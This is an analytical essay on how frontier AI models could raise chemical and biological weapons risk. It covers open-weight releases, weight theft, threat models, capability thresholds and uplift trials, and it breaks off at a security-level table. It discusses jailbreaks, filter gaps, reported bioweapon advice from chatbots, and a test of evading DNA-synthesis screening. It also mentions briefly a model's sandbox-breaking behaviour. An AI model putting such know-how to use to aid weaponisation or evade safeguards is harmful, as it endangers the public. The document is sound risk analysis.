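On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the letter's text and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

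The letter's economic case is strong. A hospital, university or small company can adapt an open-weight model to its own needs without paying frontier-model prices for every task, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on one supplier. Published weights also let more companies compete.

On safety, the signatories argue that outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders seeing it, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They accept that "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", but oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. In July, for example, Hugging Face needed a Chinese open-weight model to analyse a break-in.

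Both sides have money at stake. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) notes that business leaders resented the price of closed models, and that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had promoted open ones as a way to control costs. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never sought a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and pointed out that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop attackers. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable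 model, open or closed, and acknowledged that effective testing would have to include China.

Neither side wants open weights banned, so the dispute is mostly about the few most capable models. For those, the letter's comparison with open-source software works better in cybersecurity than in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it and distribute the fix within days. Human vulnerability to a new virus has no equivalent fix, and the letter never mentions biological or chemical weapons. Amodei's worry therefore seems well founded for any model that tests show could help make such a weapon, though it does not justify restricting the great majority of open-weight models. The most important decision is whether to release the first model at each new level of dangerous ability, because later releases of similar models add much less to what an attacker can already get.

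### How a stolen model differs from a published one

A thief with a working copy of the weights can use the model as freely as someone who downloads a published one. But far fewer people will have the stolen copy, at least at first, because a thief who wants an advantage over rivals or a high price from a buyer has good reason not to share it. Having fewer possible attackers is less reassuring if those few are a hostile government or a well-funded gang.

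A thief may also get abilities that the developer withholds from the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so the weights behind the public version probably contain most of the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Someone who stole those weights could use these abilities without being vetted.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the release is public knowledge, so researchers can download the model and test what it can do, and governments can prepare for its misuse. If a theft goes undetected, the developer may keep closing suspicious accounts and turning away legitimate biologists while someone else runs the same model without restrictions. If the thief later posts the weights online, the model becomes as widely available as any open-weight model, without anyone having tested whether it was safe to publish.

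## How threat models connect access to a model with mass harm

Someone who gains access to a frontier model, whether by theft, download or an ordinary account, still has to build a weapon and use it. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and how likely each step is. Developers use threat models to choose which abilities to test and which safeguards to add, so a wrong assumption about one step can leave a real danger without safeguards or block much harmless work.

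### The parts of a threat model

Every threat model includes an actor with some level of skill, money and patience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two such actors. One is an individual or small group with limited resources who wants a known chemical or biological weapon. The other is a better-resourced team, possibly backed by experts, that wants a new weapon that could do far more damage than Covid-19.

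The actor must also intend mass harm, and very few people do. Anthropic notes that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. This record is hard to interpret. If would-be attackers gave up because the work was too difficult, a model that makes it easier could lead to more attempts, but better help would change little if hardly anyone wanted to try.

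Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need lasting access to a model to make a biological weapon, because the work would take months and involve asking the model dozens of questions. A jailbreak that works only for an afternoon, or that makes the answers worse, would therefore be of little use. Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject and leave the model's abilities intact. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

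Anthropic listed several other ways to get lasting help, including buying a secret jailbreak, exploiting a vetted customer's exemption from the filters, and stealing the weights. It thought all of them less likely than using a publicly known jailbreak. But a stolen copy provides more lasting help than any jailbreak, because nobody can cut it off. The exemptions could also cover up to 10,000 people at a single life-sciences company.

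Developers can be wrong about how well they guard a route to mass harm. In February, Anthropic expected lapses in its filters to be rare. In August, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported an 11-month gap in the biology filters on contractors' exchanges with its models. The gap doesn't show that any contractor sought dangerous help, but Anthropic downgraded its February verdict and now calls the risk from known weapons "low" instead of "very low".

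The weapons effort itself has four broad stages.

| Stage | What the actor must do | Main obstacle | Where a model could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose a weapon and a workable plan | Telling good options from bad | Explaining and criticising the options |
| Acquisition | Get materials, equipment and a place to work | Legal controls, cost and the risk of notice | Logistics, though it cannot supply the materials |
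| Production | Make enough of a weapon that works | Practical skill and repeated failure | Working out why an attempt failed |
| Use | Expose many people before anyone intervenes | Unpredictable results outside a laboratory | Planning, though the actor can hardly rehearse |

A failure at any stage stops the effort, so help with one stage matters only if the actor can get through the others. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting through each of four stages, which gives it an overall chance of 6.25%. A model that guarantees success at one stage doubles that to 12.5%. But if the group has no chance of getting the materials, its overall chance stays at zero even if the model guarantees success at the other three stages.

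The last part is the scale of harm. Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, counting lost lives and health as well as lost output. It argues that when the possible harm is this large, even a modest rise in the chance of an attack deserves high priority.

### Novices and experts

A novice needs help at nearly every stage, and a model could give them the basic competence to make a weapon that others have made before. An expert group or a state programme can already do most of the work, but a model could help it work faster or build something new. There are far more potential novices, but each is much less likely to succeed, and the weapons they could make are probably less destructive than a new one could be.

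The danger from novices depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did the complex chemistry needed to build an explosive, and they report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

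The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can do difficult practical work, but making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus. Brent and McKelvey could judge whether the models' guidance was accurate, which a novice could not do. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model, people who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. A model may therefore help experts more than novices, who need the help more.

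The US intelligence community judges in its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state has laboratories, staff and money, and it may have a capable model of its own. Access to a frontier model would help it mainly by reducing its need for rare specialists, who are hard to recruit and whose recruitment other governments may notice. But a state has strong reasons not to use a weapon that could spread to its own people, so Anthropic's threat model includes accidental release as well as deliberate use.

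Experts also matter because they can pass for ordinary researchers. All five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved trained scientists, so a threat model limited to novices would leave out activity that a developer has already seen. The cases don't prove that experts are the greater danger, since the company's filters may have deterred novices.

### From threat models to thresholds

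Developers turn these accounts into capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called its levels High and Critical.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
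| OpenAI's High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team without world-leading specialists | Designing and using a new weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI's Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself with tools and equipment | Creating a highly dangerous new threat, or engineering a regulated or new one without human intervention |

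Both companies applied the lower threshold without waiting for proof that a model had reached it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to that degree. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 abilities, but says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model reaches the threshold. This caution makes sense because the companies can later relax safeguards that prove unnecessary, while the harm from a successful attack is irreversible.

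In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricted access to both models' advanced biology abilities.

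Anthropic announced its next pair of models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and released them on 9 November. Fable 5.2, the public version, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model. But early tests recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, and it again decided that the underlying model did not reach CB-2.

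Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these assessments closely, agreed with that decision, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he asked what result would have changed it. The question is fair because, without an answer, the company can keep finding that each small improvement falls short. Still, a fixed threshold wouldn't settle everything. In one earlier trial, Anthropic set the threshold at 2.8 times the score of people who had only the internet. Claude Opus 4 reached 2.53 times that score, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could not rule out the need for them.

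The definition of CB-2 has also changed. The February report described expert-backed teams that make and use new weapons, and left open how a model might help them. The current definition depends on whether the model can replace the scarce human experts who are now the main barrier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objected that this narrows the test by leaving out other ways a model could help. He seems to be right, because a model that let an existing team of specialists work five times faster could bring a weapon within the team's reach without replacing any of them.

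### Why biology comes first

Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic, for two reasons. An infection can keep spreading after the attack, whereas a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which gives the police a chance to intervene. Knowledge and skill are also major obstacles in biology, so a model could make the most difference there.

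Nuclear weapons get less attention because the main obstacle to building them is getting the nuclear material rather than the knowledge. Radiological weapons get less attention because they would normally kill far fewer people. OpenAI's 2025 framework accordingly set no thresholds for nuclear and radiological risks and listed them as subjects for further research.

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) accept that pandemics deserve attention but think developers have focused too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They recall a 2023 briefing next to the White House, where Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, showed officials a box of test tubes containing ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly. He said a chatbot had given him the recipe. In their view, this focus on individuals has left states and terrorist groups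 dangerously under-examined.

They also argue that tests on viruses cannot replace tests on chemical weapons, explosives or agents that do not spread from person to person, because the technical steps differ. These weapons could still kill many people. Developers who ignore them could also miss an early warning, since someone who asks about a chemical attack today may be preparing for a biological one. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack the classified intelligence to judge many of these threats, and that governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They want joint teams with security clearances and access to both.

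The criticism that developers test too little for chemical weapons is stronger than the criticism that they give priority to biology. A pandemic could do so much more damage than a chemical attack that it may deserve most of the effort even if it is much less likely. But a developer that has barely tested a model on chemistry can't claim to know that the danger is small. For Mythos 5.1, every automated test that Anthropic listed in this field concerned biology. Anthropic also asked chemistry experts to try the model. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it zero. With ratings so far apart, the evidence on chemical weapons is too limited to be reassuring.

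The complaint about the lone actor is only partly fair to Anthropic, whose February report included expert-backed teams. But Anthropic had not worked out in detail what kind of help would matter most to such a team, and it had aimed its strongest filters at the threat from novices.

### Agents with specialised biological tools

Besides general-purpose models, the relevant AI includes specialised tools that biologists use, such as models trained on genetic data that predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new design. Many of these tools are free to download, but running one takes knowledge of both biology and computing. An AI agent that works through the steps by itself could do much of this work for the user.

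The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents could make biological tools easier for non-experts to use by choosing a tool, preparing the data and explaining the results. Agents could also extend what experts can do by combining several tools to design something that would be impractical to find by hand. A model that seems harmless when tested only on its own knowledge might still be dangerous once it can operate the right software.

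The Forum's paper is preliminary and describes most of the dangers as things that agents "may" do. But it cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents could already carry out the first steps of selecting and running biological tools. A computer design is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make it and test whether it works. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order online, could eventually reduce that obstacle too.

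Agents also weaken some existing safeguards. They may be able to rebuild a restricted tool from published research, or ignore and disable a tool's safety features. Further training might restore abilities that developers removed by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Anthropic wrote in February that a sophisticated attacker with its weights could plausibly undo this removal. Leaving out dangerous data is therefore more likely to delay a capable thief than to prevent misuse.

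Some safeguards would still work against a stolen model. A company that makes DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. The Forum recommends this screening alongside closer monitoring of how agents use tools, and notes that screening methods will have to keep up with AI-altered designs.

### A worked example

A chain of probabilities shows how the parts of a threat model combine. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that there is a 10% chance each year that someone steals a developer's weights. If that happens, there is a 10% chance that the copy reaches a group that attempts an attack. The group has a 10% chance of success with the model and would have had a 5% chance without it. The risk that the theft adds is:

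0.1 × 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.0005, or 0.05% a year

That is one chance in 2,000 each year, or about 0.5% over ten years. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the added risk averages 50 deaths a year, although in almost every year the true number would be zero.

The calculation subtracts the 5% because the group might have succeeded without the stolen model. (Victims who sued the developer would face a similar question about causation.) It also assumes that the group would have made an attempt anyway. If the group tried only because it got the model, nothing should be subtracted, and the added risk would be the full 0.1%. The 5% must also include help from every other model the group could get. As open-weight models improve, that figure rises, so any one theft adds less risk even as the total danger grows.

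Anthropic deals with this by assessing both how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and how much risk there would be if all developers behaved as it does. Both assessments are necessary because every developer could truthfully say that it adds little to what its competitors already offer, and the public would still face the combined risk.

The chance of theft is probably the least uncertain of the inputs, because security experts can test a developer's defences and study attacks on similar companies. The chance that a copy reaches a willing attacker is far more uncertain, because it depends on secret markets and the intentions of a few unknown people. The model's effect on an attacker's chance of success is also uncertain. Anthropic says this is because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and its tests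 have to use safer tasks in place of the real ones.

Trials often report how many times better people do with a model, but that multiple means little here without the starting chance of success. In the example, the model doubles that chance from 5% to 10%. If it doubled the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% instead, the added risk would be 0.001% a year, one-fiftieth of the added risk in the example.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate uncertainty about each one produces much greater uncertainty about the result. Suppose the chance of theft could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the chance of reaching an attacker from 1% to 30%, and the added chance of success from 1 to 20 percentage points. The result ranges from 0.0003% to 1.8% a year, a 6,000-fold difference. A single figure such as 0.05% is useful for comparing safeguards or finding the weakest assumption, but it should not be treated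 as a measurement.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A group that has obtained stolen weights is probably more capable than average, so its chance of success at later steps should be higher too. Ignoring this underestimates the risk from long chains. For example, ten steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about 0.1%, but a group that has completed nine difficult steps probably has a much better than even chance at the tenth.

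The thief's identity matters for the same reason. If states committed half of the thefts and let a copy reach an attacker 1% of the time, and criminal gangs committed the other half and did so 19% of the time, the average would still be 10%. Security that stopped every gang and no state would prevent only half of the thefts but remove 95% of the added risk.

The outcomes of several attempts can also depend on one another. Suppose a thief posts the weights online and ten groups each attempt an attack, with the same chances of success as before. If their results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% with the model and 40% without it. But the groups are using the same model, which may give them all the same wrong advice. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is 10% with the model and 5% without it, but a success would mean ten attacks at once. The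 average number of successful attacks with the model is one in both cases, but hospitals and emergency services would find ten simultaneous attacks much harder to handle than ten spread over many years.

An attempt can also affect later ones. A failed attack might alert the police and lead suppliers to tighten their checks, which would lower everyone else's chances of success. A group that solved a difficult problem might share the solution, making later attempts more likely to succeed.

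## How much models help, as measured

A threat model needs an estimate of how much an AI model raises an attacker's chance of success. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean letting people try to make weapons. Researchers use safer tests instead, and each kind covers only some of the steps from asking a question to having a weapon.

| Evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
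|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers set questions | Whether the model has specialist knowledge | Whether a user could act on the answers |
| Expert probing | Specialists question a model and judge its help | Whether the help is accurate and detailed | What a less skilled user would get from it |
| Planning trial | People work on paper or a computer, with or without a model | Whether the model improves their answers or plans | Whether the plans would work |
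| Laboratory trial | People do practical work, with or without a model | Whether the help carries over to real experiments | Getting materials, avoiding notice and using a weapon |

The trials can measure uplift because they compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Knowledge tests and expert probing usually lack that comparison, so they show what a model can do rather than how much difference it makes.

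### Knowledge tests

The most influential knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It tests the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that it has 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 279, of which 172 need images. The two totals may refer to different versions.

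*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would be right once in 16 attempts on the shortest questions and once in 1,024 on the longest. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

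About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22.1% on a virology test. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialisms. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 56% in June 2026, and Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists.

These scores show that models have knowledge once confined to specialists but, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* says, they don't show that a user could make a virus. High scores have made the test less useful for safety decisions. When models did worse than experts, a developer could cite a low score as evidence that its model was safe. Now that models do better, safety decisions require finding out what people can do with the answers.

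### Expert probing

In April 2026 several biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays their accounts. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests models for AI companies, said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient.

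Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Relman's account is evidence that a model can produce dangerous ideas unprompted for someone who recognises their value. But the companies' reply is about what the same person could have found without a model, and a conversation with no comparison group can't show that. Experts quoted in the same coverage still thought an attack would take considerable expertise.

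### Planning trials

The first well-known trials found little evidence that models help attackers. In a planning study, RAND (2024) had small teams play attackers, some with a model and some with only the internet. The models sometimes gave troubling answers, but these generally repeated what was easy to find online. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change" the risk of a biological attack. It also called for later studies to use more models and more researchers to detect smaller effects.

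OpenAI's study of the same year gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher than those with the internet alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, found a much larger effect. Scores improved 2.53-fold, just short of the company's threshold of 2.8. However, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift trials for using very small samples, such as 8 to 10 people. With so few people, 2.53 and 2.8 are practically indistinguishable. A written plan's score is also different from its chance of success, because a plan that gets four out of five steps right may earn 80% of the marks and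 still fail completely.

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, two universities and the AI company Scale AI, ran a larger trial on computers in 2025. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program and had science degrees or similar training, typically did one long task each, with or without models. The trial used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for some tasks.

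The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values that fit the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little trouble getting past the models' safeguards to the information they needed.

But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the VCT, novices with models scored 28%, little more than half of what newer models score unaided. Much of the measured uplift may therefore be the model's own score, lowered by novices who asked the wrong question or overruled a right answer. The trial is convincing evidence that a novice can now obtain expert-level answers to many questions, but much weaker evidence that the novice understands those answers well enough to use them.

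### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers help novices with practical work in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

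The participants had five tasks, which together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to keeping cells alive and assembling DNA. The virus was of a type that doesn't cause disease. Staff trained the participants in safety and in using AI models but taught them nothing else about the work, and gave them goals instead of instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

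The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This is a null result, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap, but it doesn't prove that the models made no difference. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

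The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates closer to 50% on single tasks, which made a real difference between the groups easier to detect. The model group did better on four of the five tasks. In the clearest case, 68.8% of the model group kept cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. If models had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical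 significance.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that models helped at all was 85.5%.

Both findings can be right. Too few people completed all three core tasks to show whether models helped with the whole sequence, while the pooled analysis used far more data to estimate the effect on an average task. The pooled analysis deserves less trust than the main result, since researchers who choose an analysis afterwards may unintentionally prefer one that finds an effect. Its interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that models made people perform worse.

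The upper end of the estimate is probably its most useful part. If the analysis is sound, models are unlikely to have tripled these novices' chance of success at a typical task. Small gains at several steps can in principle multiply into a large one, but the estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors reported that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also warned that the trial covered only one threat model, a novice learning laboratory work.

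### Why the novices failed

One explanation is that practical skill is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices may also fail to notice a bad answer. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". And many people didn't use the models well. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. (Those who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more, did no better at growing cells.)

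A later analysis suggests that wrong answers caused more of the failures than the trial's first results implied. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a review by SecureBio and RAND researchers of the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as if nearly everybody had a workable plan but most lacked the skill to carry it out.

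Many people had requested several items, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 29 of the 60 used a workable combination and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The other 31 could not have succeeded however skilful they were, and they account for about two-thirds of the 48 failures.

The 41% may overstate the novices' practical skill, because those who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. And 17 people with a workable plan still failed. But predicting what newer models will do depends heavily on whether bad advice or poor technique caused the failures, since a better model can fix the advice at once. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

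The trial therefore doesn't settle how much 2026 models help novices. There is good reason to expect more uplift than in 2025, but by early November 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. Such trials are slow. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In its article, METR proposes running a trial about every six months and names a shortage of skilled staff, rather than money, as the main obstacle.

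Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Repeating the Active Site trial would cost less than 1% of that budget.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish a system card, a report of safety tests, with each major model. The most informative on biological and chemical weapons is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June. It gives the test results behind Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, though the model stayed below the CB-2 threshold.

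The strongest evidence came from an exercise in protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with somebody skilled at using AI models. Each team had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Independent experts rated two of the three generalist teams above all three specialist teams. The experts estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

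Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that the model compensated for missing specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but all the teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it. There were also only six teams, and the experts graded written strategies that nobody tested.

In another exercise, closer to the real danger, five teams of three (a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled AI user) developed plans for a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high help from AI at most stages, and the least help with acquiring materials and producing the agent. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic had run a similar trial with Mythos Preview earlier in the year. According to *CB Threat Models*, a digest of that model's system card, no participant produced a plan that graders thought both relied heavily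 on the model and could credibly be carried out.

The automated tests gave mixed results. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards a score of 0.80 as notable. It outperformed 90% of a group of skilled human participants at predicting how genetic sequences would behave. On a test of evading the safety checks of companies that make DNA, it produced workable designs for only two of ten target pathogens, below the level at which Anthropic would start to be concerned.

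Reviewers also found consistent faults. The model proposed complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, produced over-optimistic plans, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. People with more expertise benefited more from the model. This fits the laboratory trial, where novices struggled to tell good advice from bad.

The results for the unprotected version are the most relevant to weight theft. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing that version's abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were making this a priority.

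Findings differ by model. In June, Anthropic judged that its smaller Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. In July, it treated Opus 5, like Mythos 5, as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones.

All these judgements come from the company that sells the models. MCNAIR, which carried out an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026 and asked for new third-party tests, larger human trials and independent risk assessments. These requests are reasonable because Anthropic's human trials are too small to support precise conclusions, and a developer has a commercial interest in how close its model appears to be to a threshold that would restrict sales.

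### The dispute over practical skill

In a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey claimed that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They doubted that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier, and thought that the usual tests missed the help models give to people who already have some skill.

Critics reply that advice was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that models help with research and planning, but argues that the physical work still takes a laboratory, equipment and experience of how living things behave, and that every step has to succeed. She adds that the Active Site trial used a virus simpler than influenza and didn't cover using a weapon.

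Sara Hooker of the AI developer Cohere and her co-authors reviewed the research in 2025 and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. In September 2026 Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still described chatbots' net effect on present biological risk as relatively limited, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, citing a New York Times article. He was more worried about future models built specifically for biology.

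The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group with only the internet succeeded. Wrong advice also caused many of the failures in DNA assembly. Together, these findings suggest that Brent and McKelvey were right to question tacit knowledge as a barrier, at least for some common techniques. They also mean that the internet had already partly lowered the barrier before AI models did.

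But their larger claim, based partly on models from 2024, went further than the evidence, at least for novices. A year later, people with better models, no safety filters, a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials supplied still failed to complete the core tasks about 95% of the time. A novice starting from nothing would presumably have done worse.

The argument about materials is stronger than the argument about skill, because a model can't supply physical materials. But it isn't conclusive, because SFist notes that people can buy synthetic DNA and pay others to do parts of the laboratory work, and that chatbots can help coordinate these steps. The argument's strength depends partly on how carefully those suppliers check their customers.

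Better access to knowledge matters even when the knowledge is public. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says there is a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". This weakens the companies' defence that their models only repeat public information.

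Based on evidence up to November 2026, the strongest models probably give real help to people with scientific training, but they probably gave novices modest help at best in 2025. RAND may yet prove right about novices too, since the models have improved and some of the old mistakes are gone, but nobody has shown this in a laboratory.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Much less public evidence exists about the other kinds of weapon. Anthropic's June card describes a chemical trial in which ten chemists with doctorates worked separately on a new agent. Seven had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift, but publishes no scores for the two groups. With three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad performance could change the result.

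The trial's participants rated the model's help as moderate. Experts who probed the model separately rated it at or near the level of a specialist, which was higher than the typical rating in biology. They also found arithmetic errors and noticed that the model sounded equally confident whether it had looked up a figure or invented it. The plans looked plausible but ran into problems of physics and large-scale production that the model couldn't solve. These results don't show how much a model would help a real group, but the high ratings are a good reason to run a proper trial.

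None of the studies described above tested a radiological or nuclear task. The common view that models add little to these dangers rests on reasoning about skill and access to materials, not on trials. Governments may have secretly tested models on both kinds of task, but outsiders can't use secret results to judge the risk.

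## How much security it takes to stop a thief

RAND's five security levels are the closest the AI industry has to a common measure of how well a developer protects its weights. Each level should stop one of the five classes of attacker and includes every measure from the levels below it. With its experts' help, RAND listed the minimum measures for each level, but it offered the lists as guidance, not a complete standard.

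| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption, access logs, a second check at login | Almost anyone who makes a real effort |
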